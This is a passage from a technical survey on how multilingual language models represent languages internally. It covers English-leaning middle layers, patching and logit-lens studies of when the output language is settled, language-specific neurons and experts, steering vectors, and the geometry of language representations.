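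*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* reports a strong correlation between how well a model performs in a language and how closely its middle-layer routing for that language resembles its routing for English. This doesn't show that the resemblance improves performance, because languages with more training text would probably score higher on both.

A lean towards one language can also affect the content of an answer. Zhong and colleagues asked questions whose answers differ between countries, such as the month the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers at first favoured answers that suited the culture of the leading language, and later layers moved towards the answer that suited the target language. The study used only a few questions, and the lens shows only which words a state favours, so the results hint at cultural bias but don't measure it.

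### When in training the lean develops

The lean towards English can change late in training. Llama 2 was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens of English, and Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on 90 billion tokens of Japanese. Japanese became clearly visible in Swallow's middle layers, even though the model had still seen about 20 times as much English. Text from later in training seems to have more influence than its share of the total. Some of the change may also come from Swallow's vocabulary, which has about 11,000 more tokens than Llama 2's and gives the model more direct ways to write Japanese.

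Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, usually in English. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs, to try to make two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen-3 reason in Japanese. The original version still reasoned in English after 15,000 training steps, and only 6 of 192 sampled reasoning texts contained any Japanese. In a version first trained on a large amount of additional Japanese text, that share reached 100 percent within a few hundred steps.

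Jinnai then applied the logit lens at the first token of the reasoning. The original Qwen-3 switched to English at an earlier layer than the version trained further on Japanese text. Reinforcement learning on that version changed little before the last few layers, where the model that reasons in Japanese switched to non-English tokens and the other switched to English. So further training on Japanese text changed the model at many layers, while rewarding the language of the output mostly changed the last few.

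This comparison has two limits. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so Jinnai could count only English and non-English tokens. The first token of a reasoning text reflects the choice of output language more than the concepts the model works with. Still, Bayazit and colleagues also found that later training has little effect on the lean towards English. They had expected instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, usually with mostly English examples, to move the models towards English, but it produced little systematic change.

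Pretraining, by contrast, changed the estimates considerably. Bayazit and colleagues examined saved versions of two models, OLMo-2 and Apertus, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. They counted how often a layer's dominant language had a probability of at least 0.6 and differed from the prompt's language. For OLMo-2, which learned almost entirely from English, a method based on the logit lens gave a moderate rate that rose slowly throughout training. The method based on the geometry of hidden states kept the languages apart from the earliest version on, so the part of this model's lean that grows with training seems to lie in how hidden states relate to the output vocabulary. For Apertus, the estimates from both methods changed sharply between about 20 and 40 percent of the way through training. In both models, most of the change occurred in the late layers.

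### The part played by the tokenizer

A tokenizer built from mostly English text keeps common English words whole and splits many others. Harrasse and colleagues trained their tokenizer on equal amounts of each language to remove this advantage, but it still split Arabic words into small fragments. In the attribution graphs, the layers up to layer 3, about a quarter of the depth of a 12-layer model, joined these fragments into words. Arabic text therefore reaches the shared layers later, leaving fewer layers to process its meaning.

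Even the model trained on data with 20 percent from each language did better in English. The researchers attribute the remaining gap partly to the tokenizer and partly to weak features for the other languages in the late layers. Further training a copy of a model on Arabic, Chinese or German changed the late layers most, and the altered features also contributed more to joining tokens early on. But the researchers used only one tokenizer, so they could not measure how much of any lean towards English comes from it.

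The tokenizer could also help explain why English steering vectors work best. Schut and colleagues computed these vectors for 72 target words, using ten sentences per word in each language. They counted a steered sentence as a success if it contained the target word and stayed coherent. In Llama-3.1-70B, the target words average 1.39 tokens in English, 1.80 in Mandarin, and between 2.03 and 2.12 in French, Dutch and German. A single-token word may well give a cleaner vector than a word spread over two or three tokens. Computing the vectors only from words that are single tokens in both languages being compared would test this.

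How much a model splits words into tokens does not explain why some models lean towards English more than others. Gemma-2-27B splits the target words least, into an average of 1.41 to 1.64 tokens in the four other languages, but leans towards English the most of the four models. Aya-23-35B splits them a little more and leans the least.

### English or the Latin alphabet?

English is also the main source of Latin letters in most training text, so a lean towards English words could partly be a lean towards the alphabet. Transliteration can separate the two because it rewrites a word in another script by sound, without translating it. *The Latin Substrate* describes Llama 2 13B rewriting the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, so neither the input nor the output was in Latin script. Between layers 20 and 40, the logit lens showed the fragments "ka", "adu" and "va",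 which spell the Malayalam word "kaduva" in Latin letters. If the model had only translated into English, the lens would have shown "tiger".

The study measured how often such fragments were the lens's top prediction with a probability above 0.1. In Llama-3.1-8B, they appeared regularly in the upper layers for all five target scripts (Arabic, Telugu, Devanagari, Cyrillic and Greek), at higher rates than earlier work had found for translation, copying and cloze tasks. Which Latin-letter words appear therefore seems to depend on the task, with English words appearing when it requires meaning and romanized spellings when it requires sound.

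The same study also found that Latin script behaves like a default. The researchers computed a steering vector from Hindi and Arabic sentences written in both their own scripts and Latin letters, then applied it to other languages. Steering towards Latin worked for most non-Latin scripts that weren't used to compute the vector, including Greek, Thai and Cyrillic. Steering away from Latin had no consistent result, and sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic. Patching attention heads also gave an asymmetric result. A few late heads could switch romanized Hindi to Devanagari, but no small group of heads was responsible for Latin output. Similarly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, other languages depend on additional features, and English is the default without them.

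The middle layers most probably favour both the language and the script that dominated the model's training text, which in most models are English and the Latin alphabet. The alphabet alone cannot explain the lean towards English, since "fleur" and "flower" both use it and only "flower" appeared in Llama 2's middle layers. Latin letters also do not seem to have a built-in advantage, because Baichuan-2 leans towards Chinese and LLM-jp often towards Japanese. However, none of these studies ran the transliteration test on a model trained mostly on Chinese. If such a model also passed through Latin spellings on the way from Malayalam to Greek, the alphabet would have some advantage of its own, perhaps because so many languages use Latin letters to write down sounds.

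### How a second language changes English concepts

If training text shapes the shared middle layers, other languages in that text should also affect them, including how they represent English. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with their small English-only and bilingual models. They rotated the hidden states of each pair of models so that 3,000 common English words lined up as closely as possible, then compared the positions of 1,000 other English concepts.

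A bilingual model could differ from an English-only one because it was trained on less English or for more steps overall. Each bilingual model trained for 1,500 steps on English and 1,500 on the second language. Mukherjee and colleagues compared it with an English-only model trained for 1,500 steps and with one trained for 3,000. They ran each comparison once with the same English documents and once with different ones.

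| Comparison | English steps, English-only and bilingual model | Median excess, same documents | Median excess, different documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of English | 1,500 and 1,500 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Same total training | 3,000 and 1,500 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The excess is the difference between where the two models place a concept, minus the usual difference between English-only models with different random starting values. It has no natural unit, but zero would mean that the second language made no difference. It was above zero for all eight languages in all four comparisons, though some estimates for individual languages were uncertain. The larger values in the lower row probably include the effect of training on half as much English, so the upper row is the better estimate of the second language's effect.

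The models' input vectors for English words barely changed, so the effect occurs mainly in the middle layers, which languages share most. Different second languages could also move the same English concept in opposite directions on a scale. A concept space that leans towards English can therefore differ from one shaped only by English.

The experiment did not test whether concepts moved towards the associations that speakers of the second language have. The second language also made up half of the bilingual models' training text. A language with a much smaller share, such as German at 0.17 percent of Llama 2's training text, probably has much less influence.

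## At what depth is the language of the answer settled?

A model whose middle layers lean towards English still has to write Norwegian or Khmer when prompted to. In the experiments on word lists, patching could change Llama 2's output language at a relative depth of about 0.4, although the logit lens showed Chinese words as the most probable only near the final layer. However, translating single words is an unusual task, and it doesn't show at what depth the language of whole sentences is settled.

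*Language Defaults Before Content*, by Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer of the University of Oslo, addresses this with sentence translation in three open models.

### Patching a good translation into a bad one

Qian and Scherrer took sentences that exist in many languages and selected those that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, they found 550 sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates into English well from Hindi and badly from Kashmiri. On an automatic quality score from 0 to 1, the translations from Hindi had to score at least 0.9 and those from Kashmiri less than 0.5. Both prompts have the same content, so the two runs differ only in the languages and in how well the model handles them.

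They then copied the hidden state at the last token from the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time. Each prompt contains five example translations and ends with the name of the target language and a colon, so the last token plays the same role in both runs. Each copy changed a single vector before the first word of the translation, and the model then generated the translation without further changes.

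In 15 of the 22 pairs, the two directions have different target languages, and a patch can make the model write in the good run's language. In the other 7, the target language is the same in both directions, so a patch can improve the content but cannot switch the language.

A better translation after the patch could still have two causes. The copied state might contain the meaning of the sentence, or only something general, such as an instruction to write English. Qian and Scherrer therefore compared four donors, or sources for the patched vector:

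- The matched donor is the good run's state for the same sentence.
- The shuffled donor is the good run's state for a different sentence.
- The mean donor is the average state over all the good runs, rescaled to a normal length.
- The mean difference is the average state of the good runs minus that of the bad runs. Qian and Scherrer added it to the bad run's own state, whereas the other donors replace that state.

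Only the matched donor contains the meaning of the sentence being translated. If all four donors work equally well at some layer, the effect there does not come from the content. If the matched donor works better than the others, the content is present by that layer.

### English, then content, then other languages

In six Gemma pairs, the good run translated into English and the bad run into another language. Qian and Scherrer scored the output against the English reference translation with chrF++, which measures the overlap of characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. Patching before layer 15 gained less than 2 points. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled one, so a state from the wrong sentence worked as well as one from the right sentence. The mean donor gained 31.8 points, and adding the mean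 difference, a single fixed vector, gained 29.4. Between 68 and 94 percent of the outputs ended up in English.

The content appeared at layer 17. In the pairs with a shared target language, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.79 points at that layer, while the shuffled donor worsened it by 2.35. The gap between them was only 0.43 points at layer 16. These effects are small because the bad translation was already in the right language.

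The evidence from reading comprehension is clearer. The model had to choose one of four answers about a passage, and Qian and Scherrer kept questions that Gemma got wrong in one language and right in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, about chance. Because the answer is a letter from A to D in every language, this test can show at which layer the content arrives, but not at which layer the language does.

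A further experiment by Qian and Scherrer found the same boundary. They used a sparse autoencoder to remove from the matched state the features that were active for only some sentences. At layer 16, the stripped state scored 4.6 points higher than the full one, as if the details of the sentence were still noise. From layer 17 on it did worse, by 3.6 points at first and by 18.5 at layer 28. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen features did more damage at every layer, so losing features in general doesn't explain the pattern.

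When the good run's target was a language other than English, the output mostly switched at layers 22 to 24, if it switched at all. A Chinese donor turned at most 44 percent of Khmer translations into Chinese. A Swedish donor turned 12 percent of Nynorsk translations into Swedish, and a Russian donor 8 percent of Ukrainian ones into Russian. This is rather weak evidence for when the model settles on such languages, but logit lens results on unpatched prompts are consistent with it. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, the total probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed between 5 and 10 percent up to layer 23, then jumped to 38 percent at layer 24 and reached 97 percent at layer 33. The probability of Chinese characters also rose at layer 24.

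The changes came in the same order in the other two models, but at somewhat different depths. The table gives the layer where each change began, with relative depth in brackets. The last row comes from the Nynorsk–Swedish and Ukrainian–Russian pairs.

| | Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | 16 (0.47) | 18 (0.56) | 13 (0.41) |
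| Content | 17 (0.50) | 19 (0.59) | 14 (0.44) |
| Other target languages | 24 (0.71) | 28 (0.88) | 24 (0.75) |

The steps are less distinct in Llama. Its switch to English built up gradually over layers 10 to 13, and at layer 13 the matched donor was already 0.74 points better than the shuffled one. That difference is tiny next to the total effect of 46.6 points, but Gemma and Qwen had no measurable difference at this stage. Some content may therefore reach the last token while Llama is still settling the language. Dumas and colleagues had also found that the layers for language and concept overlap in Llama 3 8B.

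### Is the early signal a default?

Qian and Scherrer call the signal at layer 16 an English default. A default would be a pull towards English that appears whatever the target language is, until later layers override it. The patching results don't quite test this. The switch came early when the donor's prompt asked for English or German, which Qian and Scherrer group together as well-resourced languages in Latin script. But a donor from a prompt that asks for English may carry only the instruction to write English.

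The result for the mean difference supports this simpler reading. The vector is the average state of prompts with an English target minus the average state of prompts with another target, so any shared pull towards English cancels out. Suppose this pull is 5 when the target is English and 3 when it is Chinese. The shared 3 would be the default, but the vector contains only the remaining 2. Since the vector switched the output as effectively as the other donors did, the two kinds of prompt must already differ at layer 16 in a way that later layers use.

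When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, the logit lens showed a surge of English grammatical words, which is better evidence for a default. Applying the lens to translations from Hindi into Chinese would be a cleaner test because neither language is English.

The layer at which the output switches also depends on the language that the patch displaces. Gemma writes Kashmiri very badly, and when the patch displaced Kashmiri, all four donors switched the output at layer 17, even when the new language was Russian or Ukrainian. An early switch can therefore reflect the model's poor command of the original language. It seems safest to conclude that these models commit early to English and perhaps to other well-resourced Latin-script languages, and that the choice between most other languages takes effect later.

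Patching only the last position gives limited evidence about where any of this happens because, as Qian and Scherrer acknowledge, the model may have computed the information at other positions. A failed patch is also hard to interpret because later layers can reread the word "Nynorsk" in the prompt and overwrite a copied signal for Swedish. The model might then have settled on Nynorsk well before layer 24 without the patch revealing it.

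This may explain an odd result with sparse autoencoders. At layers 24 and 25, just 50 features captured 91 to 95 percent of the direction that separates closely related target languages, but changing those features did not change the output language. For the switch to English, replacing the whole state with a donor's put 76 to 97 percent of outputs into English. Yet 50 features captured only about half of that direction, and changing a hand-checked selection of them left English at 0 to 5 percent. How well a few features capture a language signal in the last token's state is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the signal controls the output from there.

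### The order in factual recall

In translation, the output language seems to reach the last token before the content does. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the opposite order when models complete a factual statement. In XGLM and EuroLLM, they patched the last token's state from an English prompt into a prompt in another language.

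Copying the hidden state of "France's capital is" from a middle layer into the Spanish sentence "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) often produced "París". The copy changed the relation to "capital", but the answer was still in Spanish. Copying the state of the same English prompt from a somewhat later layer into "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) produced the English "Berlin" instead of the Spanish "Berlín". The copy now changed the language to English, but the answer became "Paris" only when the state came from even later layers.

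The relation to look up appears first, then the language, then the answer. The concept in word translation also appears after the language, so the studies disagree less than they first seem to.

Fierro and colleagues interpret the last token's state as a function vector, which encodes a task for later layers to apply to other parts of the prompt. In translation, the output language is itself the task, so it makes sense for the model to determine it first. Qian and Scherrer's prompts even name the target language just before the last token. In factual recall, the task is to find a capital or an official language, and the sentence only implies the language of the answer. The model may determine first whatever the prompt makes most explicit, but nobody has tested this by, for example, adding "Answer in Spanish" to the factual prompts.

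The network's design matters too. The third model, mT5, has an encoder that reads the prompt and a separate decoder that writes the answer. In mT5, the relation and the language reached the last token at about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the decoder can access the finished representation of the prompt at every layer, so it doesn't need to collect this information in stages. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the representation of the earlier words keeps changing from layer to layer, and the model has to collect each piece of information when it is ready.

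Their donor prompt was always in English, so they measured only the layer at which English is settled. If other languages are settled later, as in Gemma, a Spanish donor might transfer its language only at a later layer, perhaps even after the layer at which it transfers its answer.

### Neurons, experts and steering vectors

Another approach is to look for the parts of a model that serve particular languages. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran up to 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through several models and recorded how often each MLP neuron was active. They computed the entropy of these frequencies across languages and picked the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, which respond mostly to one or two languages.

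This method identified about 23,000 language-specific neurons in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Layer 2 has roughly 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and the last four layers have more than 1,000 each. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered GPT-4's rating of the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while switching off random neurons barely changed it. One answer became a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English phrases. Llama 2 answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40 percent of the time, but raising the Indonesian neurons to their usual activity increased this to 99 percent.

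Switching off neurons in the early and late layers together cannot separate reading a language from writing it. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* proposes that different neurons do the two jobs, some moving hidden states into the shared region and others moving them out. In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the division by depth in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They identified experts that mostly process one language and blocked them in the early, middle or late layers. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems in the language whose experts they blocked. The average covers eight languages.

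| Language | Nothing blocked | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Chinese | 90.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| German | 88.8% | 85.6% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Average | 84.5% | 73.1% | 83.6% | 78.4% |

In an example with Chinese, blocking language-exclusive experts in early layers made the model misinterpret the question, and blocking them in late layers made it mix languages in its answer. This fits the idea that early layers process the input language and late layers produce the output language. Blocking them in the middle layers had a small effect, but this is weaker evidence because those layers have the fewest such experts. Blocking mostly hurt performance in Swahili and Bengali, so shared experts seem to be enough for well-resourced languages.

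English again differs from the other languages. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons, against about 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the others. In Qwen3, English and Chinese together have the most exclusive experts, but blocking the English ones hardly affected English accuracy at any depth. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, looked for sparse-autoencoder features that respond to every sample sentence of a language but not to strings of random tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than five features per language met this test at the layer they examined. Removing a language's top two features at a layer made the model worse at predicting text in that language only, with larger effects in later layers, but removing the English ones did almost nothing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, too, writes English mostly when no feature for another language is active. English may have few dedicated parts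 because so much of the shared processing already favours it.

Researchers have also used late-layer language signals to steer a model's output. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares steering methods on 70 questions in each of 32 languages, where the model has to answer in a different language from the question. Its score combines the share of answers in the right language with their relevance. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best method was one of the simplest, adding the average hidden state for the target language minus that for the source language. It averaged 84.5 out of 100, compared with 80.1 for activating language-specific neurons and 67.7 for an instruction in the prompt. Steering scored poorly for languages the model has barely learned, such as Tibetan (8.5) and Maltese (15.6), presumably because a vector cannot supply vocabulary missing from the model.

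Wong and colleagues found more mixed results when they compared steering with prompting. Naming the language in the prompt worked better than any steering method for translating a sentence. Steering worked better for answering a question about a long English passage, because the prompted models nearly always kept writing English.

The depth at which steering works does not reliably show where a model settles its output language. In *CLaS-Bench*, weak steering was enough in the early layers, while layers around 20 of 32 needed steering about five times as strong. Strong steering ruined the text when applied in early layers but not in late ones. Later layers can amplify or build on a change made at layer 5, so steering can work there even if the model normally chooses the language much later. The same model's language-specific neurons cluster in layers 24 to 28, which agrees better with the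 late target-language stage in Qian and Scherrer's experiments.

Nor does later always mean better. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that a good layer for steering needs both information that languages share and information that tells them apart. To find one, it computes a vector for each language and the correlations between all these vectors, and then calculates

f = λ_max / Σ λ_k

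where the λ_k are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. With 20 languages, the eigenvalues add up to 20. If the largest is 18, f is 0.9 and the language vectors are nearly identical. If it is 4, f is 0.2 and they are mostly distinct. The paper measures how separable the languages are as 1 − f, and it selects layers where the two values are equal. Since they always add up to 1, this simply means a layer where f is 0.5.

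The rule picks the layer before anyone trains an autoencoder or tests the steering. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, steering at the selected layers gave a good balance between writing in the right language and writing well. However, a layer that works well for steering need not be where the language of the answer is settled when the model runs without steering.

### The right concept in the wrong words

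If the late layers turn a concept into words of the target language, they can fail even when the earlier layers succeed. Bafna, Li and colleagues propose in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) that many poor answers in less-resourced languages come from failures at this last step. They gave Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 words to translate from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, and applied the logit lens to the last ten layers.

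A word counts as understood if any layer before the last shows a correct translation in any language other than the source. The share of failures due to wording is the number of words the model understood but got wrong in the end, divided by all the words it got wrong. For example, if the model gets 65 words wrong and understood 39 of them, the share is 60 percent. The share averaged 59.4 percent for Llama and 49.6 percent for Aya. It was highest for target languages with little training data, reaching 91.1 percent when Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi.

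In both models, about 92 percent of the correct final answers had already appeared in another language in a middle layer. English accounted for 48.5 percent of the correct middle-layer outputs in Llama and 30.7 percent in Aya, and most of the rest were in other well-resourced languages. The models switched to the target language in about the last four layers.

The measure probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it accepts a correct answer from any of several middle layers in any of dozens of languages, while the final answer has to match a listed translation exactly. A correct but unlisted synonym in Marathi would count as a wording failure. Understanding and wording are also not completely separate, because Aya's middle layers did up to 33 percentage points worse with some target languages than with others. With Telugu as the source, Aya often failed to understand the word. Still,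 the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 understood about as many words as the 8-billion version and expressed more of them correctly, so scale seems to help mainly with wording. It did not remove the problem, and Bafna and colleagues tested the larger model on only four language pairs.

Failures to put a known answer into the target language make up a smaller share of errors when the model first has to recall the answer. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.2-3B for facts such as Thailand's main religion in six languages. When it answered correctly in Japanese, the logit lens showed the English answer ranked first around layer 21 and the Japanese answer ranked first only in the last layers. Of all the wrong answers, 21.7 percent had a correct English answer in the middle layers, and the other 78.3 percent did not. This kind of failure is probably more common in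 word translation because the prompt already contains the concept.

Many of these wording errors do not come from missing vocabulary. When Lu and colleagues asked the same model to translate the English answers directly, it got 56.1 percent right, compared with 21.3 percent on the factual questions. Both tasks relied on the same late layers but only partly on the same neurons. Lu and colleagues therefore subtracted the model's average state on factual prompts from its average state on translation prompts, and added the difference at layer 21 while the model answered the factual questions. This raised the share of correct English answers that the model also expressed correctly in the target language from 39.56 to 67.74 percent. The gains were largest for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. So the model can often translate from English to the target language but doesn't fully use that ability unless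 the prompt asks for a translation.

The last step can also produce the wrong language. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 8B, which often switches to English when a user writes in another language. Across 15 languages, only 36.5 percent of its answers were in the right language on every line. They replaced the first token in the wrong language with the token that a multilingually tuned version of the model would have written. This raised the share to 68.9 percent overall, and from 8 to 37 percent in Hindi. Each word the model writes becomes part of the text it continues, so one error in the last layers can determine the language of the rest of the answer.

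The tuned lens showed that English tokens dominated the early and middle layers whether or not the answer stayed in the right language. Tokens of the target language overtook them in the last few layers only when it did. The neurons with the most influence on the wrong token were also concentrated in the last layers, and editing just 100 of them greatly reduced the drift into English. Mixed-language prompts may disrupt the same late switch to the target language. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports that they did so in the Qwen model it studied, which favours English until its final layers become specific to the target language. BLOOM does not have this lean towards English.

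## Do the middle layers lose track of which language they are reading?

To continue a Hindi text in Hindi, a model must keep some information about the language at every layer. Each layer computes only from the hidden states that the layer below produced, at the current position and at earlier ones, so if every position had lost the language by layer 16, layer 17 could not recover it. Experiments can settle how clearly the middle layers represent the language and whether this information interferes with meaning shared across languages.

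### Sentences sort by language at every layer

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (October 2026), the linguists Mikaela Martins and Jonathan Dunn tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. They took 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. At every layer, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence into one vector of 2,048 numbers. They then averaged each language's sentence vectors to find its centre, and checked which of the three centres each sentence was closest to.

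At layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98 percent of the sentences in each language were closest to their own language's centre. If a layer represented only content, a sentence would be about equally far from all three centres. The lowest figure at any layer was 96.5 percent, for Spanish at layer 2. On transcripts of TED talks, the lowest was 92 percent, for French at layer 3. Both lows were in early layers, not middle ones.

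Martins and Dunn also trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences per language. Its average F-score, where 1 means no errors, was 0.91 at layer 1 and never fell below 0.88, and the last layer did no better than the middle ones. Thai scored almost 1 because no other language in the collection uses its script. Hindi scored only about 0.75 because the classifier confused it with other languages written in Devanagari.

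The high score at layer 1 suggests that the classifier relies mostly on the words themselves, since the model has barely processed the sentence by then. Traces of those words can stay in the residual stream up to the last layer, and averaging over all tokens collects them. The classifier could recognise a German sentence at layer 8 because it contains "nicht", even if layer 8 makes no use of that. Martins and Dunn did not run the same classifier on the input tokens alone, which would have shown how much of the score comes from the words.

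### Strings that fit two languages

Their other experiments largely avoid the problem. They collected 70 sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (this document will be published this week), and had native speakers of each language check them. In most layers these sentences fell between the Spanish and Portuguese clusters. Martins and Dunn conclude that the model tends to treat them as Spanish, especially in later layers.

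That conclusion is shaky. Most of the strings were closest to the Spanish centre at ten of the 16 layers, but at layer 8, 77 percent were closest to the Portuguese one. At layer 15 every string was closest to the French centre, even those that followed a clearly Spanish sentence. The centres came from parliamentary speeches, and short news sentences may differ too much from those speeches for the comparison to work in late layers.

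The priming test is more informative. Martins and Dunn put a clearly Spanish, Portuguese or French sentence before each string and measured how far the string's vector moved, excluding the added sentence's tokens. The string itself stayed the same, so any movement had to come from the context. A French sentence moved the vectors the most, and its effect was much smaller in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. So the middle layers reflect the language of the surrounding text as well as the words at each position.

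They take the small movement at the two ends as a sign that those layers already identify the string's language more firmly. Layer 1 has a simpler explanation, since attention has had only one layer to bring in the context. They also found that a Portuguese sentence moved the strings more than a Spanish one, which would fit if the strings started nearer Spanish. However, some of the difference may come from the content, because the Spanish and French sentences both meant "there is no way out", while the Portuguese one meant "I informed him about this yesterday".

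### Whole sentences and single positions

*CLaS-Bench* concludes that early layers are mostly language-neutral and later ones language-specific, whereas Martins and Dunn's classifier did best at layer 1. The *CLaS-Bench* probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained to tell one language from others, were more than 99 percent accurate from layer 14 of 32 onwards. The average vectors of the benchmark's 32 languages also became steadily less alike with depth and differed most at layers 22 to 32.

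The two studies' results probably differ because the probes in *CLaS-Bench* appear to have classified single tokens, while the other study classified averages over whole sentences. A comma's representation contains no information about the language until attention adds context, but a sentence average includes every word even in the earliest layers. *When Less Language is More* (2025) supports this explanation, since it examined only the final token of each prompt and found the languages weakly separated in the lower layers.

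The language signal in the middle layers also does not depend on averaging whole sentences. Bayazit and colleagues pooled only five consecutive positions from each question, and the geometry of Llama 3.1's hidden states still mainly reflected the language of the question.

### How a classifier can succeed when meaning is shared

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one for content and one for language. Three sentences have content values 1, 2 and 3 in both Portuguese and French. The language value is 10 for Portuguese and −10 for French. So the first sentence is (1, 10) in Portuguese and (1, −10) in French, and the centres of the two languages are (2, 10) and (2, −10).

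A classifier can always identify the language from the sign of the second number. The first Portuguese sentence is 20 away from its French translation and only 1 away from the next Portuguese sentence, so a plot would show two tight clusters, one for each language. Both languages represent content in the same way, so a probe that learns from Portuguese to pick out the first sentence by a content value below 1.5 also works in French. Subtracting each language's centre gives every sentence the same numbers as its translation.

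This could be true at every layer of a model, and a classifier would succeed at all of them. We also learn little from classifiers and centres about how large the language part is. The table gives distances from the first sentence when the second number is ±10, ±1 or ±0.1.

| Language offset | To its own centre | To the other centre | To its translation | To the next sentence in its language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
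| 10 | 1 | 20.02 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.2 | 1 |

The classifier and the comparison with centres identify the language correctly every time in all three rows, but in the last row the closest vector to any sentence is its translation. If the offset were 10 at layer 1, 0.1 at layer 8 and 10 at layer 16, both tests would still score 100 percent at each layer and miss the change. Averaging a language's sentences cancels the differences in content, so the distance between two centres measures only the difference in language.

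Something close to this happens in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) used two methods to identify the language of sentences at three depths in the model. One was a linear classifier. The other assigned each sentence the language of the sentences most similar to it, which fails if those are in other languages.

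| Layer | Similarity of translations | Linear classifier | Nearest sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.59 | 94.2 | 83.7 |
| Middle | 0.92 | 91.8 | 55.3 |
| Last | 0.38 | 92.5 | 71.7 |

The last two columns are F-scores out of 100 on a collection of sentences in about 200 languages. In the middle layer, the linear classifier did almost as well as at the start, but a sentence's nearest neighbours were much less likely to share its language. Lopo and colleagues compared this with LaBSE, a model trained specifically to give translations the same vector. In LaBSE's last layer, the linear classifier scored 70.9 and the nearest-sentence method only 3.9. Qwen's middle layer is therefore much less language-neutral than LaBSE's last layer.

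*LinguaMap* finds languages almost indistinguishable, which seems to conflict with Martins and Dunn, since both average over tokens. In Qwen-3-32B, English exam questions and their Spanish or French translations had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 from layer 6 to layer 55, and Hindi ones just under 0.9. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 are still 14 percent of that length apart, which can easily be enough for a classifier to separate them. The similarity may also come partly from a component that all texts share, which Martins and Dunn removed by standardising the vectors at each layer. Unlike *LinguaMap*, *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* compares translations with unrelated sentences and, like Wu and colleagues, finds the widest gap in the middle layers.

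### Languages as shifted copies

The example assumes that a language only shifts the hidden states and does not change the directions that encode content. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) tested this assumption in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, using the encoder XLM-R and 88 languages. For each language, they computed the mean hidden state and the directions that accounted for most of the variation around it, typically 335 of 768 dimensions.

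They then forced the hidden states for one language into the region of another, which made the model's predictions much worse. When they centred the other language's region on the original language's mean beforehand, predictions in the middle layers were only moderately worse than with the original language's own region. The regions therefore have similar shapes and orientations and differ mainly in position. At layers 6 to 11, the remaining difference between two languages was on average equivalent to rotating a region by less than five degrees.

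They also shifted hidden states from one language's mean to another's, much as *CLaS-Bench* later did for steering. Doing this and fitting the states to the new language's region raised the share of predicted tokens from that language's vocabulary from 10 to 47 percent, and lowered the original language's share from 75 to 21 percent. The directions that separated languages stayed nearly the same from layer 5 to layer 9, as if those layers mostly changed other parts of the state.

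Chang and colleagues also found directions that encode a token's position in the text and its part of speech in the same way for every language. They conclude that languages do not strictly occupy one shared space, and that one has to project the states onto particular directions to see what they share. Dumas and colleagues proposed a similar structure for translation prompts, the sum of a concept part and a language part. But part of speech is a much simpler property than meaning, and XLM-R does not generate text. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) shows a similar layout in a model that does, Qwen2.5-7B, where layer 19 has one axis for language and others for whether something is true or false.

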